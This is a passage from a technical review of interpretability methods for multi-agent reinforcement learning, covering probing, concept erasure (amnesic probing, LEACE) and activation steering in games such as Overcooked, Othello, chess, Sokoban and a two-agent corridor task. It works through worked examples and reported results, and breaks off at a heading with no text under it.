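In Overcooked and the Prediction Game, the players share a reward. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) compared training conditions in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where the players' interests partly conflict. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect in each of 100 rounds. Defecting pays more in any single round, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Each agent played half its episodes against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent, whose five random probabilities set its chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent had to work out from the play which kind of opponent it faced.

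Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. In another condition, Weis and colleagues told the agent at the start of each episode whether its opponent was a learning agent or a simple one and, if it was simple, what its five probabilities were. These agents ended up defecting. They no longer needed to infer the opponent's strategy, but they still needed to respond to it. The equivalent in Overcooked would be to tell the agent its partner's cooldowns, which it would still need for assigning work but would no longer have to infer from the partner's behaviour.

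Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation by the agents' ability to adapt within an episode. They froze an agent that had learned to adapt to simple opponents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Weis and colleagues did not probe the networks, so their evidence for inference is behavioural. Cooperation is an indirect measure of inference because it depends on how both players learn. There is more direct evidence from an agent trained only against simple opponents, which moved towards the best response to particular opponents during an episode.

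Agents trained only against another learner also ended up defecting. But their training left out the simple opponents and the initial training on recorded play between them, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity.

### Depending on memory and needing it

Many standard training tasks create less need for memory than their designers intended. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, audited 37 cooperative scenarios. A Dec-POMDP is the usual formal model of a team whose members each see only part of the state. They trained recurrent and feed-forward agents on every scenario, with ten random seeds each, and measured need by the memory–reactive gap,

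$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}}),$$

where $J$ is the average return of the recurrent or the feed-forward policy. They measured dependence by history–action relevance,

$$\text{HAR} = I(H_t; A_t \mid O_t),$$

which is how much an agent's memory $H_t$ reveals about its action $A_t$ to someone who already knows its current observation $O_t$.

An agent's actions can depend on memory that it does not need. Suppose that an Overcooked agent has the same view in many episodes and gives its partner each of two jobs half the time. If it chooses by remembering which job the partner did faster, HAR is one bit, the highest possible value for two equally common actions. If it chooses at random, HAR is zero. But HAR is also one bit if the agent chooses by whether it has delivered an odd or even number of soups, which is unrelated to the partner and does not improve the score.

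HAR exceeded its threshold in all 37 scenarios, but memory significantly improved returns in only 16 of them, or 43%. The table also counts the scenarios that passed the two tests described below, which measure how agents' behaviour is linked.

| Scenarios | Memory improved returns | Private information flow | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle worlds, including a landmark task (MPE) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
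| Team combat (SMAX) | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Robots with a separate agent for each group of joints (MaBrax) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked, with hidden information | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

The threshold for HAR was low. Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within an episode, recalculated the measure, and counted dependence as present if the real value exceeded the average of the shuffled ones. Even with no dependence, an estimate would exceed that average about half the time. They also declared a property absent only if no agent showed it under any of their training methods. The finding that memory helped in 16 scenarios comes from a stricter test, which compared paired training runs at the 5% significance level.

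In the audit, memory did not help agents in any layout of the original Overcooked. They could see the whole kitchen and had trained together, so they had no unknown partner to work out. Memory did help the agents in Mon-Williams and colleagues' earlier study of the same game, because their partners had hidden speeds. A probing result from Overcooked therefore can't be interpreted without knowing who the partners were.

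Memory can be useful in a task even when agents with memory do not perform significantly better than agents without it. In Hanabi, players have to infer what a hint implies about their own cards, yet memory brought no significant gain. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to training methods that fail to exploit a recurrent network in this game, so better methods might produce a gain.

Private information flow measures how much one agent's history and current observation help to predict a teammate's action, beyond what the teammate's own history and observation reveal. With complete histories and perfect estimates, it would be zero for any team whose members choose their actions separately, because the teammate can base its action only on what it has seen. Positive estimates therefore come from summarising the histories and from limited data, and are better understood as a sign that one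 agent's view makes the other's action easier to predict. The measure still seems to track hidden information, since it passed the threshold in 1 of 5 layouts of the fully visible Overcooked and in 9 of 11 layouts of the version that hides information from teammates.

Directed action information measures how much one agent's past observations and actions help to predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate's own past predicts, averaged over the episode. It does not control for the teammate's current observation, so it can detect a teammate that sees what the other agent has just done and responds. In the particle worlds, it was highest when a speaker that knew the goal had to guide a listener that did not. But it can be positive even when the teammate is not responding to the other agent. If one robot sees a ball rolling towards its teammate a moment before the teammate does,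 the first robot's past will help to predict that the teammate moves aside.

Tessera and colleagues caution that all these measures capture statistical dependence, not causation. As a step towards a causal test, they added noise to the observations of feed-forward agents in two of the particle worlds. Performance fell more in the world where actions had shown stronger dependence on observations.

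The distinction matters less for a recurrent agent's memory as a whole, because the network computes its action from the hidden state. If HAR is truly positive, different memories lead to different actions. But a hidden state contains many facts at once, and they vary together. An Overcooked agent with a slow partner may encode both the partner's speed and the low number of soups delivered so far. Its choice of job could depend only on the number of soups, and both HAR and a probe for the partner's speed would still give positive results. To find out which fact the choice depends on, researchers have to change what the hidden state encodes about the partner while leaving the rest unchanged.

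## Removing information about other agents and measuring what changes

The simplest way to change what a hidden state encodes is to delete part of it. If an Overcooked agent assigns jobs by its partner's speed, then deleting the part that a probe uses to decode speed should make it assign jobs worse. If nothing changes, the agent probably didn't need the information in that form at that point in the network. Almost any large edit makes a network play worse, though, so researchers also have to delete an equally large, different part of the hidden state and compare how much performance drops in each case.

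### Projecting out what a probe reads

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, developed this test for language models. The output of a linear probe with weight vector $w$ depends on the activations $h$ only through the number $w \cdot h$. Subtracting the part of $h$ that lies along $w$ makes this number zero:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w .$$

A probe for a variable with several values has a matrix $W$, with one row of weights per value. The same operation then projects the activations onto the null space of $W$, which contains every vector that $W$ maps to zero:

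$$h' = (I - W^{+}W)\,h , \qquad \text{so} \qquad W h' = 0 .$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $W$. One projection is rarely enough, because other directions may also correlate with the variable. Elazar and colleagues train a new probe on what remains, project again, and repeat until a new probe's score is within one point of the score from always guessing the most common value.

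They used this method on the final layer of BERT and measured how well the model could still predict words. Before any removal, the model predicted 94% of the words correctly, because they were visible in its input.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
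| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could decode phrase boundaries well (always guessing the most common value scores 59%), but removing this information did no harm. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in an earlier layer. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the loss from removal was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship, and the losses are hard to compare because the method removed far more directions for some properties than for others.

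The random control matters most for grammatical relations. Removing information about them lowered BERT's performance by 87 points, but removing 738 random directions from its activations, which have only 768 dimensions, lowered it by 82. Very little of the 87-point loss can therefore be taken as evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations.

Elazar and colleagues ran a second control, in which they gave the model the true value of the deleted property and retrained its output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can account for the damage. Accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so that projection must have removed something else. For a game-playing agent, the equivalent would be to delete the opponent's goal, supply the true goal as an extra input and retrain the output layer.

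### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated probes with a single formula. It rests on a theorem about linear predictors trained on a convex loss, such as the log loss used in logistic regression. Such a predictor can learn nothing about a variable exactly when the activations have the same mean for each of the variable's values. To hide an opponent's card from logistic regression, it is therefore enough to make the average activations in games with a King equal to the average in games with a Jack. The formula does this with the smallest possible mean squared change:

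$$r(h) = h - A^{+} P A\,(h - \mu) .$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation vector. The matrix $A$ rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, $P$ projects onto the rescaled directions that correlate with the variable, and $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Erasing a variable with $K$ values requires removing at most $K-1$ directions. For the 41 grammatical relations in BERT, the limit is 40 directions, compared with 738 for repeated projection.

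Even with this guarantee, a simple threshold can still recover information about the opponent's card. Suppose one activation is always 0 when the opponent holds the Jack, while with the King it is 1 three times in four and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, so the formula does not change this activation. But if the cards are equally common, the rule "King if the activation is above one half" is right 87.5% of the time, and the next layer can apply it with a single nonlinear unit. The activation's AUC as a score for the King is 75%. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same general point, that equal means do not guarantee a chance-level AUC for every linear score.

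That paper also contrasts the overall guarantee with one that holds within each category of a task. For example, a unit might be positive when a nearby opponent wants the left-hand food and negative when a distant one does, with the signs reversed for the right-hand food. If near and distant opponents are equally common, the unit's average is the same for both goals, so the formula again changes nothing. But among nearby opponents the unit's sign identifies the goal perfectly, and an agent that can see the distance could use that information.

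Later layers may also restore what an eraser has removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part-of-speech information from any one of BERT's first seven layers, new probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. *LEACE* therefore proposes "concept scrubbing", which erases the variable from every layer in turn. In a recurrent agent, researchers would have to do this at every time step too, because the opponent's next move may reveal its goal again.

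An agent may use information about its opponent's goal and still play normally after researchers erase it, because the agent also stores it elsewhere or recomputes it. If behaviour doesn't change, researchers should therefore fit new probes, including nonlinear ones, to later layers and time steps. If those probes can still decode the goal, unchanged behaviour is not good evidence that the agent didn't need that information.

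### Damage that looks like use

Correlated features cause the opposite mistake. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a linear probe can use other features even when the variable's own features would give perfect accuracy. The proof covers probes trained to put the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. If another feature also separates those examples, using it increases the distance, so the trained probe depends on both features. Projecting out the probe's direction then alters both.

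A small example shows how this could mislead someone studying an opponent's goal. Suppose an agent has two activations. The first is positive when there is food on the left, and the agent goes left exactly when it is positive. The second encodes the opponent's goal, which the agent ignores. Opponents often want the same food, so the probe for their goal has the slanted direction $w = (0.6,\ 0.8)$. For activations $h = (1,\ 2)$, we have $w \cdot h = 2.2$, and the projection gives

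$$h' = (1,\ 2) - 2.2\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (-0.32,\ 0.24) .$$

The first activation has changed sign, so the agent walks away from the food. After removing information about the opponent's goal, a researcher would see the agent play worse and might conclude that it had been using that information.

Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem on four text datasets, one of them synthetic. As the correlation between the unwanted variable and the main task grew, repeated projection removed more of the information needed for the main task, until the classifier did no better than chance. When they started from a classifier that didn't use the unwanted variable, projection produced one that either used it or was less accurate. They say this undermines amnesic probing, which treats a fall in accuracy as evidence that the model uses the variable.

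LEACE trains no probe, so their proof doesn't apply to it directly. But it has to equalise the mean of every activation across goals, including activations that encode visible facts. If opponents usually want the nearest food, positions correlate with goals, and the eraser has to change the activations that encode positions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the activations and a task label. In a game, the obvious task label is the agent's own move. Preserving its covariance with the activations might also preserve the goal's effect on the move, which the researcher wants to delete.

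Random directions are a weak control for this kind of damage, since most of them have little to do with food or positions. A better control would be a second eraser fitted to goals shuffled among examples with the same visible state, as in the control for probes, so that it removes only the information about the goal that can be inferred from that state. If the real eraser harms adaptation to the opponent more than the shuffled one does, correlation with the visible state can't explain the difference.

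### Policies that must act through named concepts

In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) built networks that first estimate a list of named concepts, such as a teammate's position and orientation, and then choose an action from those estimates alone. Because each concept has its own labelled estimate, there was no need to search for directions. Training penalises wrong estimates in addition to the usual objective of earning reward. Grupen removed a concept by replacing its estimate with a fixed value, then measured how much reward the agents lost.

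In a cooking game, Grupen trained ten of these policies and tested each over 100 episodes with five random seeds. The kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so two agents could work together or separately. In one pair, one agent took tomatoes to the pot while the other fetched dishes and delivered soup. Their reward collapsed when Grupen blocked every concept about the teammate. Another pair had trained to estimate the same facts about each other but didn't need them. Each agent cooked on its own side, and the same intervention did not reduce their reward.

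Grupen then blocked the concepts one at a time. For the agents that worked together, only the teammate's orientation mattered. The result was the same when the substituted orientations came from real play, so unnatural inputs didn't cause it. But new policies trained without an orientation concept relied on whether the teammate was holding soup, so the task could be done without the signal the first agents had used.

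In Capture the Flag, blocking concepts showed that the two red agents had different roles. One lost reward only when Grupen blocked concepts about itself, the attacking blue agent or its own flag, as one would expect of a defender. Its teammate needed the concepts for both flags and all the other players, which fits an attacker. Observing their play confirmed both roles.

A third game, Clean Up, shows that changes in reward can suggest the wrong relationship between agents. In this game, fruit grows only if an agent cleans a river. When Grupen blocked concepts, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 rose and fell together, which suggested that the two were coordinating. But an analysis of which interventions had similar effects found no link between what these agents represented about each other. Agent 1 was relying on the nearest pollution and on the orientation of agent 4, which did the cleaning.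 Without either estimate, agent 1 ran into agent 2 and lowered its reward, even though agent 2's network had not been edited.

These experiments can't settle what an ordinary network does, because Grupen trained the policies to estimate the concepts and made them choose actions from those estimates alone. An ordinary network may never compute a teammate's orientation, or may compute it without using it to choose its moves. The concepts were also mostly visible facts, and the policies had no memory. Blocking a teammate's orientation is therefore much like hiding part of the teammate from view, which would also disrupt a policy that only reacts to what it sees. Including another agent's hidden goal as a concept, which the policy had to infer from earlier moves, would come closer to testing opponent modelling.

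*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used similar policies but corrected wrong estimates instead of blocking them. The corrections partly compensated for differences between the training simulation and the real world. This is further evidence that such policies use their concepts, although their design again requires them to.

### Activity shared between two players

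Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, removed information from ordinary recurrent agents. They chose what to remove by finding activity that varied together in two interacting players, without using a probe. They first applied this analysis to mice, recording prefrontal neurons in both animals at once, and then to artificial agents.

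The agents were a chaser and an explorer on a 10-by-10 grid, each with a 7-by-7 field of view and a recurrent network of 256 units. Both earned reward for visiting new tiles, and the chaser also earned it for colliding with the explorer. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' standardised activations, with one row per time step and one column per unit. The analysis factorises the covariance between them:

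$$X^{\top} Y \propto W_X\, \Delta\, W_Y^{\top} .$$

The first columns of $W_X$ and $W_Y$ are the pair of directions, one in each network, along which activity has the largest covariance. Each later pair has the largest covariance possible at right angles to the earlier pairs. The diagonal entries of $\Delta$ are these covariances. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as shared if its covariance and its correlation both exceeded the 97.5th percentile of values from randomly time-shifted recordings. The directions in the shared pairs span the shared subspace.

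They then took the chaser's top ten shared directions as the columns of a matrix $P$ and replaced the chaser's activations $h$ with $(I - PP^{\top})h$ before computing its action. In 100 new episodes, chasers collided with explorers less often, kept them in view for less of the time and stayed further away from them. Removing a similar amount of activity along 25 other directions caused no significant decline. The ten shared directions therefore matter more for chasing than the amount of activity in them would suggest.

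It is less clear what those directions encode. Two networks might share activity because they receive similar inputs or because their players do similar things. Zhang and colleagues tested the first possibility with agents trained without social rewards, which had almost no shared directions even when they could see each other. Identical actions did not account for the shared activity either. In the socially trained agents, the partner's behaviour explained some activity that the agent's own behaviour could not, and it explained more in the top shared direction than in the network as a whole.

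In the mouse data, coordinated movement made up only 9% of the variation in the animals' behaviour, so much of the shared activity could reflect something else. The behaviour of both mice together explained about 28% of the shared activity in one class of neurons. Of that explained part, 20% came from partner behaviour that was not coordinated with the mouse's own. The shared subspace therefore contains information about the partner, but it also contains information about the mouse itself and about coordinated behaviour, and the measured behaviour leaves a large part of the shared activity unexplained.

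If the agents' shared subspace is similarly mixed, deleting it removes all of this, so the loss of chasing can't be attributed to information about the explorer alone. The control also doesn't rule out that removing the shared directions disrupts movement of every kind. As in the landmark agents, only a few directions in the activations affect the choice of action, here at most four out of 256. The control matched the amount of activity removed but not its effect on the scores, and the shared directions might overlap more with those four than the control's directions do.

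All three reported measures concern the explorer, and a chaser stuck in a corner would do badly on each. Counting the new tiles the chaser visited would help to distinguish an agent that had stopped chasing from one that could no longer move sensibly. Even a chaser that explored normally but no longer chased might have lost only information about the explorer's visible position, which is part of the chaser's input whenever the explorer is in view.

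### Selective loss

Kuhn poker can illustrate what a convincing result would look like. The agent described earlier plays many hands against each opponent and learns whether that opponent bluffs. In one possible setup, half the opponents never bet with the Jack, half always do, and all bet with the King. When the agent faces a bet, it should call with the King and fold with the Jack, whoever the opponent is. The right reply depends on the opponent only when the agent holds the Queen, in which case it should fold to opponents that never bluff and call those that always do.

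Now a researcher deletes the opponent's type from the agent's memory. An agent that holds the Queen and has no idea which type it faces should believe that a bet means a King with probability

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12} = \frac23 .$$

This is below 3/4, so it should call every bet. Against opponents that never bluff, that costs it one chip per bet. Against those that always bet it should play exactly as before, and its play with Kings and Jacks shouldn't change at all. An agent that had suffered general damage would probably misplay those hands too. (A real network may not treat a deleted memory as an average opponent, so a different pattern with the Queen wouldn't prove that the agent had never used the opponent's type.)

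In a grid game with hidden goals, researchers need three measures. They can test ordinary play by having the agent collect food alone, and reactions to an opponent by placing one in its way. They can test adaptation to the opponent's goal by comparing the agent's actions at moments when its view is the same but the opponent's earlier movements pointed to different food.

| Collects food alone | Reacts to a visible opponent | Adapts to the hidden goal | Most likely explanation |
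|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The agent used the deleted information to adapt |
| Yes | No | No | The edit also removed the opponent's visible position |
| No | No | No | The edit caused general damage |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The agent didn't need the information, or recovered it |

The first row is a selective loss, which would be much stronger evidence of opponent modelling than a fall in total reward. But it wouldn't establish how the agent uses the information. The deletion might, for example, trigger a cautious routine that the agent follows whenever its memory of the opponent is unusual. To test whether the agent would move to block whichever food item it believed the opponent wanted, researchers have to make it represent the wrong item.

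## Inserting a false belief about another agent

Suppose an agent and its opponent are equally far from two food items, one on the left and one on the right. Sharing an item halves its value, as in Petran and Edelkamp's game, so if the agent believes the opponent will go left, it should go right. A researcher then changes the agent's activations to represent the opponent as going right, without changing what the agent sees. If the agent acts on this representation, it should switch to the food on the left.

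The agent's switch to the left makes sense only if it uses the inserted value as information about the opponent. Activations that represent the opponent's target may overlap with those that represent the agent's own, but an edit that only pushed the agent's own plan to the right would send the agent right.

### Adding a vector and copying activations

The simplest such edit, called steering, adds a vector to the activations while the network runs:

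$$h' = h + a\,w .$$

Here $w$ is a direction associated with the value the researcher wants to insert, and the number $a$ sets the size of the push, or dose. The researcher can take $w$ from a probe's weights or use the mean difference, which is the average activation vector in games where the opponent goes right minus the average in games where it goes left.

An example from Kuhn poker shows how to choose the size of the intervention, $a$. Suppose the agent holds the Queen and faces a bet, and a probe decodes a probability of 0.6 that the opponent has the King. For a two-class probe, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot h + b$, so adding $a\,w$ to the activation $h$ raises these log-odds by $a\lVert w\rVert^2$. Moving $p$ from 0.6 to 0.9 takes an increase of $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$, which gives $a = 1.79/\lVert w\rVert^2$. As before, this change should turn a call into a fold. But the calculation guarantees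 only that the probe will output 0.9, and whether the agent folds depends on which directions in $h$ the rest of the network uses.

Activation patching copies activations from another run instead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher stores one component's activations during that run, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

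In a game, the stored activations would come from a game in which the opponent has the other goal or card. The two games can't look identical to the agent, because identical histories produce identical activations and there would be nothing to copy. The opponent in the source game must therefore have behaved differently. Copying a recurrent agent's whole hidden state would then give it the complete memory of that other game, and its behaviour could change even if it stored nothing but a list of moves. To test for a belief, researchers have to copy less. They can, for example, copy only the position along one direction $v$ of length one:

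$$h'_B = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v ,$$

where $h_A$ comes from the source game and $h_B$ from the current one. This has the same form as steering, except that a real game sets the dose.

### Edited boards in Othello and chess, 2022–2024

Much of the standard of proof for these edits comes from earlier work on game boards. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random but legal games of Othello, giving it only the lists of moves. A two-layer probe could decode the state of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%. They then edited the activations until the probe decoded one disc as the other colour, and checked whether the network's predictions of legal moves changed to match. As the probe was nonlinear, they couldn't simply add its weights, so they adjusted the activations $x$ by gradient descent:

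$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x} .$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the mismatch between the probe's output $p(x)$ and the altered board $B'$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They had to repeat the edit in several successive layers, because each layer could partly restore the original disc from information the edit had not changed.

Li and colleagues compared the $N$ legal moves on the altered board with the network's $N$ most probable moves, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. Across 1,000 edits that led to positions reachable in real play, the average number of errors was 0.12, compared with 2.68 without an edit. Across another 1,000 that led to boards no legal game can reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. These cases are especially convincing because the network can't have memorised moves for such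 boards. Li and colleagues compared their edits with no edit, not with random edits of the same size. The lack of that comparison matters less here than it would elsewhere, because a random edit is very unlikely to produce the exact set of legal moves for a particular altered board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that a linear probe and plain steering are enough if the labels are "mine" and "yours", which also worked in Garg's comparison. Adding the probe's vectors at every layer reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 for flipped discs and from 2.73 to 0.02 for erased discs. A vector for "black" would mean opposite things on alternate moves, so inserting a belief requires finding the terms the network uses to encode it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that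 later work found linear board representations even in a transformer with one layer and a single attention head.

Late in the game, the network often computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has a simpler method for nearly full boards. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors. A successful edit therefore shows that a representation can determine the output, but doesn't rule out other computations that also determine it.

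Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, extended this work to human games by training networks to predict the text of 16 million chess records one character at a time. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen chose a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece, leaving the written record unchanged. After this edit, 92% of the larger network's next moves were legal on a board without the piece, compared with about 41% without the edit.

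The edit had side effects, such as making nearby pawns harder to decode. In the smaller network, editing a single layer succeeded between 7.7% and 85.5% of the time, depending on the layer, so an edit that fails at one layer is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

### Whose skill did the chess network represent?

Karvonen also decoded and changed the network's representation of player skill. A linear probe on the larger network classified White's rating as below 1550 or above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network. To change the representation, Karvonen computed the difference between the network's mean activations in 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games. The network then played Stockfish, a strong chess program, on its weakest setting, with this vector added, subtracted or left out.

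| Win rate of the larger network (%) | Skill vector subtracted | No edit | Skill vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal starting position | 11.9 | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| After 20 random moves | 5.9 | 16.7 | 43.2 |

General damage to the network could explain the losses. The rise from 16.7% to 43.2% is much stronger evidence, because damage doesn't make the network play better. Karvonen suggests that after 20 random moves the network continues the game as if the players were weak. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill, which supports this.

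But this skill is not the opponent's. The network learned to continue human games, and knowing how good a player is helps to predict that player's next move. The vector changed how well the network itself played, as one would expect if the vector represents the strength of the player to move, or the general standard of the game. Online chess sites usually pair players of similar strength, so an average over games can't easily separate White's skill from Black's.

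A test of opponent modelling would change only the network's representation of the other player's skill. If the network then represented that player as weak, it might set a trap that only a weak player would fall into. But a network trained to imitate people could do this because people set such traps against weak players, without working out that the trap is likely to work.

### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

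Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, edited a reinforcement learning agent, which was trained to earn reward rather than to predict moves. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a single player pushes boxes onto targets. Each layer of its recurrent memory has 32 numbers for every square of the board. From these numbers, linear probes could decode whether the agent would step onto a square and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. They could also decode whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction it would next push one.

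Bush and colleagues designed 25 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 25 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Rotating and reflecting these gave 200 levels of each kind. Without edits, the agent took the short route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route began. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar length.

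| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random vectors often succeeded too, perhaps because an agent diverted from one of two routes tends to take the other. Their success rate also varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors. Without this control, a 56% success rate for the box's route would look much more impressive than it is. The third-layer results are convincing, and they concern what the agent did over a whole episode.

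But Sokoban has no other player, so these edits changed the agent's own plan. Jeon and colleagues' driving experiment inserted predictions about other road users, but measured the effect on a decoded plan rather than on the driving. Apart from steering experiments on language models that play card and matrix games, the closest test of a belief about another agent is a much smaller study.

### The corridor experiment

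In a 2026 personal project, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao adapted the Sokoban method to a task with two agents. The agents start at the bottom of a 9-by-7 grid and head for goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's, and both receive a penalty if they enter the same bottleneck together. Cao fitted logistic-regression probes to one agent's recurrent memory to predict which corridor its partner would head for. The probes' F1 score rose from 0.344 at the start of the episode, about chance for three corridors, to 0.903 by step five.

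Cao then scaled the probe's vector for a corridor to the size of the agent's memory state and added it to that state during live episodes. The agent's action probabilities shifted slightly at the moment of injection, but its longer-term behaviour did not change. Of the three corridor vectors, only the right-hand one shifted the probabilities more than a random vector did, by a factor of 1.35. Cao measured the shift by KL divergence, which is above zero whenever two distributions differ, so a shift means little unless it clearly exceeds the one caused by a random vector. A small excess for one vector out of three could easily be chance.

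The intervention may have failed because the probe decoded little more than the partner's location. By step five, the partner has probably moved towards its corridor, and the agent can see where it is. Cao reports no baseline trained on visible positions to rule this out. The new observation the agent receives at every step could also quickly overwrite a false belief. Bush and colleagues renewed their edits during the episode for as long as they were relevant, whereas Cao describes an effect only at the step of injection.

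The task may also give the agent little reason to respond to the injected belief. The agent's destination is fixed, so believing that its partner is heading for a different corridor shouldn't change its route, although believing that both are about to enter the same bottleneck might make it wait. A stronger test would have specified in advance when the agent should wait and checked whether the injection made it do so.

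Cao's explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor is not necessarily one that the policy uses. The memory state passes through nonlinear gates before a final layer reduces its 2,016 numbers to 256, and information about the partner may be spread across many weak directions.

Cao also points out that both agents ran on the same weights, so the decoding result has the shared-weights problem described earlier. Decoding starts at chance, which counts against the simplest version of this problem, in which the agent's own goal reveals its partner's. But once the partner has moved, the network could still apply its own policy to the partner's position. Cao concludes that future agents should have separate weights.

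### Why a probe's direction can miss the policy

Cao's geometric explanation is easy to work through with two activations. Let $z$ be the partner's goal, +1 for right and −1 for left, and let

$$h_1 = z + 0.5\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad h_2 = z + \varepsilon_2 ,$$

where $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ are independent standard normal noise. The policy reads only $h_2$. When $h_2$ is positive, the agent acts as if its partner were going right.

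The best linear probe weights each activation by its signal divided by the variance of its noise. This gives $1/0.25 = 4$ for $h_1$ and $1/1 = 1$ for $h_2$, so the probe relies mostly on the activation that the policy ignores. Scaled to length one, its direction is

$$\frac{(4,\ 1)}{\sqrt{17}} \approx (0.97,\ 0.24) ,$$

and only about 24% of a push along it reaches the policy.

Suppose the partner is going left and a researcher adds a push of length 2 towards "right". On average, $h_1$ rises from −1 to 0.94, but $h_2$ rises only from −1 to −0.51. The probe's log-odds are $8h_1 + 2h_2$, which rise from −10 to about 6.5, so at these average values the probe gives "right" a probability of 99.8%. Checking the edit with the same probe would therefore suggest that the edit had worked almost perfectly. Yet the share of cases in which the agent acts as if its partner were going right rises only from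 16% to 30%.

The mean difference points equally along both activations. A push of the same length in that direction would raise the figure to 66%. Karvonen's results for raising skill fit this pattern. After random openings, the mean difference increased the smaller network's win rate from 15.7% to 31.3%, while a vector from the probe increased it only to 24.7%. In the larger network the two were almost equal. (For lowering skill, the probe's vectors reduced the win rate more, but there general damage may have helped.)

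More than four in five random directions in this two-dimensional plane would move $h_2$ further than the probe's direction does, though half of them would move it the wrong way. KL divergence doesn't measure whether a shift is in the right direction, so a probe vector could easily fail to beat a random one on Cao's measure. However, a random vector of 2,016 numbers usually overlaps very little with any one direction that the policy uses, so the example shows only that Cao's explanation is possible.

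Experiments on other networks have also found that the directions a probe reads can differ from those that affect behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a language model's activations into thousands of separate features. Removing a truth probe's whole direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe changed it on 6.8%, while removing 16 features that both aligned with the probe and strongly affected the output changed it on 12.1%. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which studied a recurrent network that solves Sudoku puzzles and mazes, removing probe directions had about as little effect as removing random ones. A failed injection along a probe's direction is therefore only weak evidence that an agent ignores the information.

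### What a convincing positive result needs

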